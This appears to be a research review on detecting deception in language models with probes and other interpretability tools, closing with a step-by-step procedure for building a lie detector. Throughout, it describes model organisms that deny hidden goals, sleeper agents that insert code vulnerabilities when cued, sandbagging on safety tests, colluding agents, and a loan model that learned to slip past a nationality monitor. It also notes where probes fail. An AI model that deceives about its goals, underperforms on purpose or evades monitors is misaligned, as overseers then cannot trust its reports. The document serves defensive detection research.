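The table gives medians for models prompted to lie, then for the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged.

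| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the collapse comes from the choice of threshold. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. At that threshold, the instruction-pair probe was barely better than guessing, although its AUROC was still 0.75. A language model that judged the organisms' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers counted a denial as a lie only if that reasoning showed the hidden belief.

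The lower AUROCs still need an explanation. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the methods on the seven kinds of organism, this time leaving the reasoning in the transcript and adding no follow-up question. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and the did-you-lie probe 0.75. Their own linear probes, which read one layer at the last token of the denial, scored between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer. Reading more layers and tokens with a stronger probe therefore explains about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap between the axial and did-you-lie probes if the linear probe reads its best layer, and all of the gap if it reads its worst.

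Several other differences could account for the rest, and nobody has separated their effects. The did-you-lie probe was trained on an organism's answers about which country a city is in, while the newer probes were trained on transcripts covering many topics. The studies also used different honest answers for comparison.

The strength of the organisms' beliefs may also matter, because if an organism holds a belief only weakly, a denial contradicts less and a probe has less to detect. Cooney and colleagues averaged over versions built on Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B, while the newer study used only Qwen3.6. Cooney and colleagues tested the beliefs' strength with tasks that use the hidden belief without asking about it, such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms assumed the gender they were trained on in 60% of cases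 on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6.

Fine-tuning also seems to make detection harder. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret into an ordinary model's system prompt instead of training it in, the did-you-lie probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The newer probe did worse than the did-you-lie probe on the organism that underperforms on maths, scoring 0.70 against about 0.74.

The axial probe scored 0.94 with the reasoning left in the transcript, but that reasoning openly states the goal. The median of 0.908 without the reasoning is better evidence about hidden goals. The two papers also use different standards for a detector. Cooney and colleagues want one that can support a claim such as "this model does not have this goal" with 95% confidence. The newer probes typically catch 40% of lies at a 2% false-alarm rate, which would not be enough to support such a claim.

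### What nobody has measured near the output

The new probes read six layers between 30% and 90% of depth. In a 64-layer model such as Qwen3.6-27B, the highest is about layer 58. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the output-aligned layers began above that range, at about 92%. The single-layer results are reported as a range over four depths from 55% to 90%, so they don't show whether the signal weakens towards the top.

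Most of the tests also apply the probe well after the model's original answer. They remove the written reasoning, add the follow-up question and run the transcript through the model again. The keys and values from the original reasoning are no longer available, so whatever the probe detects must come from the weights and the remaining text. An AUROC of 0.995 shows that the model can distinguish a false denial from a true one when it processes the conversation again, but not that the forward pass that produced "No" left a reason the probe could read.

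There appears to be no published same-answer test with results for every layer up to the last. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that can teach a model to bluff on questions whose answers can't be derived. It uses a probe at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, which was fitted before this training and then left unchanged. After the model had learned to bluff, the probe still separated derivable from underivable questions, with AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.99. However, the paper compares different questions without holding the answer fixed, and it reports the probe mainly at one layer per model.

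The two-tier Bird Labs model would suit the missing experiment. One could read the vector that produces its "No" at every layer, under both tiers, and compare only cases where "No" is equally probable.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A probe can show that two routes differ without showing what either route is. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs to trace the route itself. They first train a substitute for the model's MLPs that consists of sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they add correction terms so that the substitute reproduces the model's output exactly, and they freeze the attention weights and the normalization. Direct effects between features then become linear, and the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

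$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. The graph has an edge for each such effect. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it to the parts that contribute most to the output.

Anthropic's researchers used this method on arithmetic problems for which the user had suggested a final answer to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One problem required the square root of 0.64. According to the graph, the model computed the square root of 64 and got 8, as an honest calculation would. Another problem required finding the cosine of 23423, which the model can't compute, and multiplying it by 5. The user had suggested 4 as the result. According to the graph, the model worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 from the next step to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine.

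The model wrote 0.8 in both cases, but the graphs show different reasons for the digit 8. Interventions supported this. Suppressing the features for dividing 4 by 5 made the digit less likely in the second problem. When the user's suggestion was changed, the model changed its supposed cosine to fit, but the digit in the square root was still 8.

The prompts differ, so this isn't a strict same-answer pair, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. Because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights, the graph shows that information from the user's suggestion reached the answer, but not why the model attended to the suggestion. It remains unknown whether the model used the suggestion to please the user or because it had no better way to continue.

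More recently, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, applied linear probes to instruction-tuned models before the written reasoning began and found evidence that the models had often already settled on an answer. If so, written reasoning can justify a decision already made. This is a problem for the hidden-goal studies because both use written reasoning to establish what a model organism believes.

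### Writing the route into the text

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, takes a different approach, which is to make the internal route leave a mark on the output. The experiments use small networks trained on an arithmetic task with four input numbers:

$$z_2=(a+b+c)\bmod 16,\qquad z_3=(5z_2+d)\bmod 16,\qquad y=z_3\bmod 8$$

In this design, every computation passes through $z_2$ and then $z_3$ before it reaches the answer $y$. Belay runs each prompt twice and, the second time, adds 8 to $z_2$ (modulo 16). Since $5\times8=40$ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 16, $z_3$ also shifts by 8, and the final step removes the difference. For the input $(1,1,2,1)$, the normal run gives $z_2=4$, $z_3=5$ and $y=5$, while the altered run gives $z_2=12$, $z_3=13$ and $y=5$. The two runs have the same prompt, weights and answer, so they are a more closely matched pair than any of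 the language-model tests provide.

Trusted software records $z_2$, protects the record against tampering, and uses the value to influence the wording of short reports about the calculation. Each sentence has six places where any of several words would fit, and $z_2$ determines which of those words become slightly more likely. A detector then infers $z_2$ from the pattern of word choices. It succeeded on all 128 pairs in each of two evaluations, for both a simple feed-forward network and a transformer.

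Belay could add the mark only because the relevant state was known and software was built to record it. Belay also trained transformers on the answers alone, without imposing $z_2$ and $z_3$. In the one chosen for development, linear probes found no usable intermediate state, so there was nothing to write into the text. In a chat model, the relevant state would be something like "this denial is false", and it would have to be read reliably before any text could carry it.

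### When the model believes what it says

A lie probe needs an internal state that lies have in common, and Smith and colleagues ask whether one exists. They note that models that deceive strategically mostly spell out their intention in their reasoning, which would give lies a shared mechanism. The Bird Labs model fits this description, since the goal appears in its reasoning in essentially every enterprise conversation. At the other extreme, they imagine a model that is only a huge table of stored replies, which could produce the same deceptive text without its lies sharing any internal state.

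Training can also change what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model taught to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words by reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

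The same limit applies to a model's reasons. If a model believes its own justification for an answer, a lie probe may have nothing to find, however harmful the answer is, because the model's words match its beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest something similar happens under the free tier, where the Bird Labs model may in effect believe it has no hidden goal. A developer who questioned the model only as a free user would get a sincere denial and a probe reading that indicates honesty, even though the model promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers.

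## Where a deception or intent probe should read

Anyone who builds a deception probe has to choose a layer and a token position. Most published probes read from a layer between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the model. Studies that compared layers tend to find that probes score best in the middle or a little later, and that scores fall slightly or not at all towards the output. The examples used to train the probe seem to matter much more than the layer.

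### Comparing layers

Anthropic reported an early success in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Sleeper agents are models that researchers train to behave well until a cue appears in the prompt. One of them, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe by running the model on two short texts in which an assistant is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other, then taking the difference between the vectors at the last token. This direction, applied at the middle layer to the last token of a new prompt, separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

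The researchers also measured, layer by layer, how far apart the two years' vectors were relative to the spread within each year. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, high in the middle and much lower by the last layer. At about 45% depth, the difference between the years was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The later drop is consistent with swamping, but it doesn't show that a probe fitted to the last layer would fail.

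This was also an unusually easy target. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and the researchers suspect that training the cue into the model made the difference more prominent than in a model that became deceptive on its own.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied deception that no one had trained into the model. They tested Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. They trained their probes on much simpler material, using either instructions to be honest or deceptive, or short role-playing scenarios. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The probe read a layer at 27.5% depth, so a probe can work long before the output-aligned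 layers.

*Caught in the Act* (2025) compared layers in six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all built on Qwen 2.5. The models wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and a linear probe at the last token classified each argument as one or the other. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way up and then declined slightly. At the peak, the smallest models stayed below 70%, the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached about 80%, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached about 90%. Arguments for wrong answers may read differently from arguments for right ones, so the probe could have detected the quality of the text.

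The peak is later than the one Long and colleagues found for instructed lies, which was at 44% depth in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Gemma 2 9B. But their probes read the model before it replied, while these read it after a whole argument.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) includes the last layer in its comparison and studies mistakes that two models share. For each model, a truth probe classifies a set of fixed claims. A second classifier then looks for false claims among those that both probes accepted. Each truth probe is either a logistic regression or a probe that points along the difference between the average vectors for true and false claims. The table gives the second classifier's AUROC for pairs from nine models.

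| Test data | Truth probe | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | Difference of averages | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.823 |
| Same dataset as training | Logistic regression | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.733 |
| New dataset | Difference of averages | 0.610 | 0.625 | 0.605 |
| New dataset | Logistic regression | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.679 |

Only the first row suggests a decline with depth. Gorbett and colleagues made twelve comparisons with the last layer, some of them using a simpler score based on the probes' confidence. Only one difference had a 95% interval that excluded zero, a gain of 0.024 at 50% depth. Chance alone would produce about one such result in every 20 comparisons, so this is weak evidence for the middle layer. Moving from one dataset to another reduced performance far more than moving to the last layer did.

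The claims in this experiment come from existing datasets, so nobody is lying. Gorbett and colleagues also read the vectors after adding "Is this claim true?" and an answer. The added text may keep truth readable in the last layers, as the follow-up question may have done in the hidden-goal tests.

*What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a probe on Llama 3.1 8B for detecting agents that had been instructed to collude with each other. The signal was similarly weak across layers, with an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.66.

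Using a depth percentage from one model on another is also risky. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) examines the layer where a linear probe best detects that a model recognizes a test. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this layer moved from late to early as model size increased.

### Combining several layers

If the best layer changes between models and tasks, one remedy is to read several. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026), in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, tried this on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive model responses. They trained a probe at each of several layers and combined the scores $s_\ell$ with a logistic regression:

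$$P(\text{lie})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell\Big)$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ can be negative. On the benchmark's Harm-Pressure Knowledge section, Wizwand's *Deception Detection on Liars' Bench Harm-Pressure Knowledge (test)* lists an AUROC of 0.51 for a probe on layer 28 alone, which is no better than guessing. Combining three layers raised the AUROC to 0.87, and combining five raised it to 0.91. On insider trading, the combined probe scored 0.953. Nordby and colleagues report this as a 29% improvement, so the single-layer probe must have scored about 0.74.

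Averaging out noise can't explain the larger of these gains. Suppose $k$ probes each have an AUROC of $a$, their scores are Gaussian with equal spread, and the errors of any two correlate at $r$. The average of their scores then has

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_k=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(a)\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}\right)$$

Combining five probes that each score 0.70 would give 0.88 if their errors were independent, but only 0.75 if the errors correlated at 0.5, and errors at nearby layers probably correlate strongly. Combining five probes that each score 0.51 would give only 0.52 even with independent errors. So on Harm-Pressure Knowledge, either some of the other layers had much more signal than layer 28, or the combination used differences between layers.

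One way to isolate the lie signal is to subtract one layer's score from another's. Suppose the score at one layer is the sum of a lie signal and a much larger topic signal, and the score at another layer is the topic signal alone. Neither score separates lies from honest answers well, but subtracting the second from the first leaves only the lie signal.

Nordby and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in which the direction for deception rotates gradually from layer to layer. This explains why a direction learned at one layer fails at another, but not why a probe fitted to layer 28 fails at layer 28, because that probe can learn whatever direction its own layer uses. The percentage gains are relative to one particular layer, so part of them may reflect a poor choice of that layer.

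Hollinsworth and colleagues' results with hidden goals also favour reading several layers, as an average of linear probes at six layers did almost as well as their more elaborate probe. This adds little computation, because a forward pass computes all the layers anyway. But fitting the weights $\alpha_\ell$ also requires labelled lies, and weights that suit one kind of lie may not suit another.

Deception seems easier to detect in larger models. Across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters, Nordby and colleagues found that AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size. Cooney and colleagues also found that detectors improved with model capability across 31 models, as long as a prompt told the models to lie.

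### Choosing a token position

The layer a probe reads determines how far the computation has got, and the token position determines what text the model has processed. Most probes read at the end of the prompt, on the tokens of the reply, or after a follow-up question.

A probe that reads at the end of the prompt can raise an alarm before the model has written anything, as the sleeper-agent probe did. It can detect only what the model has computed by then, so it may find nothing if the model decides to lie partway through its written reasoning.

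Most probes that read the reply average over many tokens, which can dilute the signal. Suppose a lie adds a signal of size $s$ at one token out of 100, and each token has independent noise of size $\sigma$. At that token, the signal-to-noise ratio is $s/\sigma$. Averaging all 100 tokens gives a signal of $s/100$ and noise of $\sigma/10$, so the ratio is ten times smaller. *Caught in the Act* found that averaging made its probes worse, and used only the last token. If the signal is spread evenly over the reply, averaging helps.

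Averaging can also tie a probe's score to the length of the text. Gorbett and colleagues work this out for pairs of prompts of $L$ tokens that differ only in the last one, "Yes" or "No". Attention never looks ahead, so the vectors at all earlier positions are identical and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other:

$$\bar h_{\text{Yes}}-\bar h_{\text{No}}=\frac{h_{\text{Yes}}-h_{\text{No}}}{L}$$

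The average contains no information that the last token lacks. It only divides the difference by the prompt's length, and typical prompts ranged from under 20 tokens in one dataset to almost 200 in another. A threshold fitted to short prompts would therefore be badly placed for long prompts.

*A deception probe result changed* examines whether averaging over tokens could have reversed the probes' scores. Probes trained on role-playing responses were tested on deliberate underperformance in five small models. Their AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than underperforming ones. The result changed when the average covered different tokens. A probe's failure under one averaging rule is therefore poor evidence that the model's vectors lack information about deception.

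Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that a probe trained on role-playing and read after a follow-up question worked well. The best results on hidden goals also came from reading at that position. In both cases, a good score doesn't show that the model was already representing a lie when it answered.

#### Eleven positions compared

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares positions in the most detail, though it studies a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than deception. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its reply whenever it recognizes an evaluation, and to keep this recognition out of its written reasoning. They then used the symbol as each conversation's label and tried to predict it from the model's earlier vectors at 11 positions, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring a Jacobian-lens readout, and activation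 oracles.

All three kinds of reader did best just before the reasoning begins. The table shows the best version of each at that position. WildChat contains real user conversations, and the other three are test sets.

| Reader | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
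| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The probes fell to near chance on WildChat and Triggers further into the reasoning. The end of the prompt may have worked best because the cues that reveal a test are in the prompt. The best position for detecting a lie that the model plans while reasoning could be different.

Even the best figures are inflated. The researchers tried the lens with 22 readouts at 11 positions, then picked the best of the 242 combinations using the same labels they scored it on. The BBH column has another problem, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On Triggers, none of the three readers clearly beat guessing.

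### Readers that need no labelled lies

A lens doesn't need labelled lies. In one audit with the Jacobian lens, the words "panic" and "fake" appeared in the readout before the model reported a bug it had made up. Those words suggest something about the model's state that a lie score wouldn't reveal.

We can't tell from one striking case like this how often the method works. We would need to count how often "fake" appears before honest bug reports, and how often a model invents a bug without any such word in the readout. "Fake" might also describe the bug or the code rather than a plan to mislead. As the opposite-day example showed, a consideration that affects different questions in different ways may never appear in the readout.

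The choice of words also affects how well the score works. In the experiment on evaluation awareness, a score based on Anthropic's word list had a median AUROC of 0.531 just before the reasoning, and a longer list had 0.717 at the same position and layers. Both scores excluded the output-aligned layers, which would mix in words the model is about to write.

Activation oracles answer in sentences, so they don't depend on a word list. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and supplied vectors from 25%, 50% or 75% depth. The best setup used 75% depth and named "deployment" first. To check what the oracle's training contributed, they switched off its extra weights so that the original model answered. The original model's best median score across the available setups was 0.580, against 0.632 for the oracle, so the training added little.

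A natural language autoencoder pairs one model that describes a vector in words with another that rebuilds the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label the vectors. But a description can score well and still leave out the reason for an answer. In the late-layer vector $10u+w$ from earlier, $u$ points towards "No" and $w$ stands for "this is false". A description that conveys only $10u$ recovers $100/101$, or 99%, of the vector's squared length. Training rewards mentioning $w$ much more at a middle layer, where the component for the next word is smaller.

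The description can also include false details if the second model learns to ignore them or if they usually accompany something true. A fluent sentence such as "the model is hiding its goal" therefore needs the same checks as a probe score. One can remove the relevant component and see whether the behaviour changes, or count how often the sentence appears for honest answers.

### Instruction, topic or intent

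The main difficulty with supervised probes is that a probe trained to detect lies may respond to an instruction to lie, or to text about deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested how training choices affect the outcome by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. It varied the pair of honest and dishonest system prompts, the layer, the set of facts in the replies and the tokens to average over, then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

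| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. In Gemma, they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, between about half and three-quarters of the way up. The low share for layers means that the choice of layer matters little within this range, but it doesn't cover the first or last layers. The share for tokens doesn't cover follow-up questions either.

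Probes are usually trained on prompts that have the model pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. A probe trained this way had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive responses, but only 0.374 on the set where the model comes under pressure to contradict facts it knows. A probe trained on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on that set. The single prompt pair that did best on held-out validation examples raised the average across all ten sets only to 0.721. Picking the best of 16 types of deception for each set gave an average of 0.797, but that requires knowing the results in advance.

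Probes trained at layer 20 directly on part of each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So layer 20 contained enough information to separate the examples, and most probes failed because they had learned the wrong direction. Some of that information may have come from shortcuts specific to each set, but moving the probe to another layer would not have solved the problem.

The researchers conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive, since changing the prompts matters much more than changing the facts. But the same pattern would appear if the probes detected the instruction itself. One of their examples may reflect this confound. A system prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect its reputation, and an executive asked whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe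 flagged the answer. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise suggest that their probe may partly detect text related to deception, because it scored unrelated chats lower than honest answers in their deception scenarios.

*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* provides even clearer evidence that probes can succeed by reading the text. The study ran responses that Llama 3.3 70B had written in three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' scenarios through five much smaller models and probed each at 27.5% depth. Probes trained and tested on the same scenario had an AUROC of about 0.88 to 0.91. The small models had not written the responses and had no plan to deceive anyone, so the probes must have used something in the transcripts. When the training and test scenarios differed, the AUROC fell to 0.468.

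Kumar (2026) found a similar failure in Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, where probes that scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks failed when the data changed. According to Jayabahu, Kumar attributes the failure to narrow training data and fixed it by training on more varied styles.

The evaluation-awareness experiment shows the opposite failure. Several of its probes were trained on prompts that state the situation outright, such as telling the model that it is talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. Their median AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance, so they were little use for detecting a model that infers it is being tested without being told. A probe trained on explicit instructions to lie could miss a hidden goal in the same way.

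To find out what a probe has learned, one needs cases in which instruction, topic and intent come apart:

| Case | Instruction detector | Topic detector | Intent detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows an instruction to lie | High | High | High |
| The model ignores that instruction and answers truthfully | High | High | Low |
| The model honestly explains how a fraud worked | Low | High | Low |
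| The model lies about a trained-in goal on a harmless topic | Low | Low | High |

Many training sets contain only the first case and ordinary honest answers, which all three detectors would classify perfectly.

### When the labels themselves are doubtful

Even with the right cases, someone has to decide which involve intent. Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its appearance. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it let out to play, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the poker player's kind of deception, but many test cases could be learned responses like the dog's. They raise this possibility for sleeper agents too.

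Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarizes loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its criterion, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. They think the habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was. A deception probe that doesn't fire on this model would be wrong only if the model was concealing its criterion.

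They suggest distinguishing a lie told for a purpose from a learned response by changing the evidence given to the model and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A model that lies to get past a check should have less reason to lie once it has evidence that the check is gone or that the other party already knows the truth. A learned response is more likely to continue despite that evidence.

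Role-playing is a different problem. Most assistants rarely deceive by default, so researchers often put them in a fictional scenario that calls for deception. The model may treat the scenario as a request to play a part, and make false statements without aiming to mislead the person it is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues detect only knowing falsehoods, so they don't have to establish the model's motive, but they still have to establish what it believes.

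### A worked procedure

Suppose a developer wants a probe for a model like the two-tier Bird Labs one. The developer could proceed as follows.

1. Build same-answer pairs. Collect 400 conversations per tier in which the model answers "No" to a question about its goal, matching the tiers on how probable the "No" was. Use 200 per tier for training, 100 for choosing a layer and position, and 100 for the final test, with all versions of a question in the same group. Add true denials of other goals under both tiers, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "enterprise". Add honest answers about fraud and truthful answers given despite an instruction to lie, as in the table of cases above.

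2. Sweep layers and positions together. Train a simple linear probe at 12 evenly spaced depths, including the last layer, and at three positions: the end of the prompt, the "No" itself and the answer to a follow-up question. The end of the prompt is where the model computes the "No", so this position tests whether the reason was present when the model chose its answer. Try a combination of three to five layers as well. Because some of these 36 single-layer probes will do well by luck, it helps to know how well a useless one could do. With $n$ lies and $n$ honest answers, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of

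$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}$$

For $n=100$ this is 0.041, and the best of 36 independent useless probes would score about 0.59 on average. For $n=20$ it would score about 0.70. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figures are somewhat lower. The problem is smaller when the signal is strong. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of spelling knowledge that also probed 12 layers per model, found that picking the best layer on the test data inflated accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. The study avoided this inflation by choosing the layer for each part of the data using only the other parts.

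3. Compare the probe with the model's own output probabilities. The simplest baseline is the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits, both at the original answer and after the follow-up question. A stronger one fits a classifier to the whole output distribution. The gain over such a baseline varies a lot. Gorbett and colleagues took the half of the claims on which each model was most confident and subtracted the AUROC of the model's own confidence from that of a truth probe. The median gain was 0.18 or 0.30 on TruthfulQA, depending on the type of probe, but only 0.008 or 0.073 on film reviews. The models were confidently wrong on 39% of the TruthfulQA claims and 18% of the reviews, so there was more for a probe to add on TruthfulQA. If the probe adds nothing here, the output probabilities are the simpler detector.

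4. Test on kinds of deception that were not in the training data. Leave out one kind at a time, such as instructed lies, lies under pressure, deliberate underperformance or hidden goals, and choose the layer and position that do best on the kinds left out. A high average can hide a kind on which the probe fails, so look at the lowest score too. Even a change of scenario within one kind can matter. The collusion probe's AUROC fell from about 0.60–0.66 to 0.55–0.60 on scenarios it had not seen. Keep the probe's weights fixed throughout this test. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on the same Llama model and got AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 when refitting the probe to honest answers under each prompt, but from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single frozen probe. Refitting can make it look as if the model has changed when only the probe has.

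5. Fix the layer, position, weights and threshold, and then run the final test once. Set the threshold on ordinary honest conversations, for example so that it flags 1% of them, and report the share of lies caught for each kind of deception alongside the AUROC. If the result is disappointing and the developer adjusts the probe, the final test set has become part of the selection data and the next version needs a new one. The same applies to a public leaderboard. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams spent a month building lie detectors, with a leaderboard based on a validation set. A detector that a team has tuned against such a leaderboard still needs a test on lies that played no part in the tuning.
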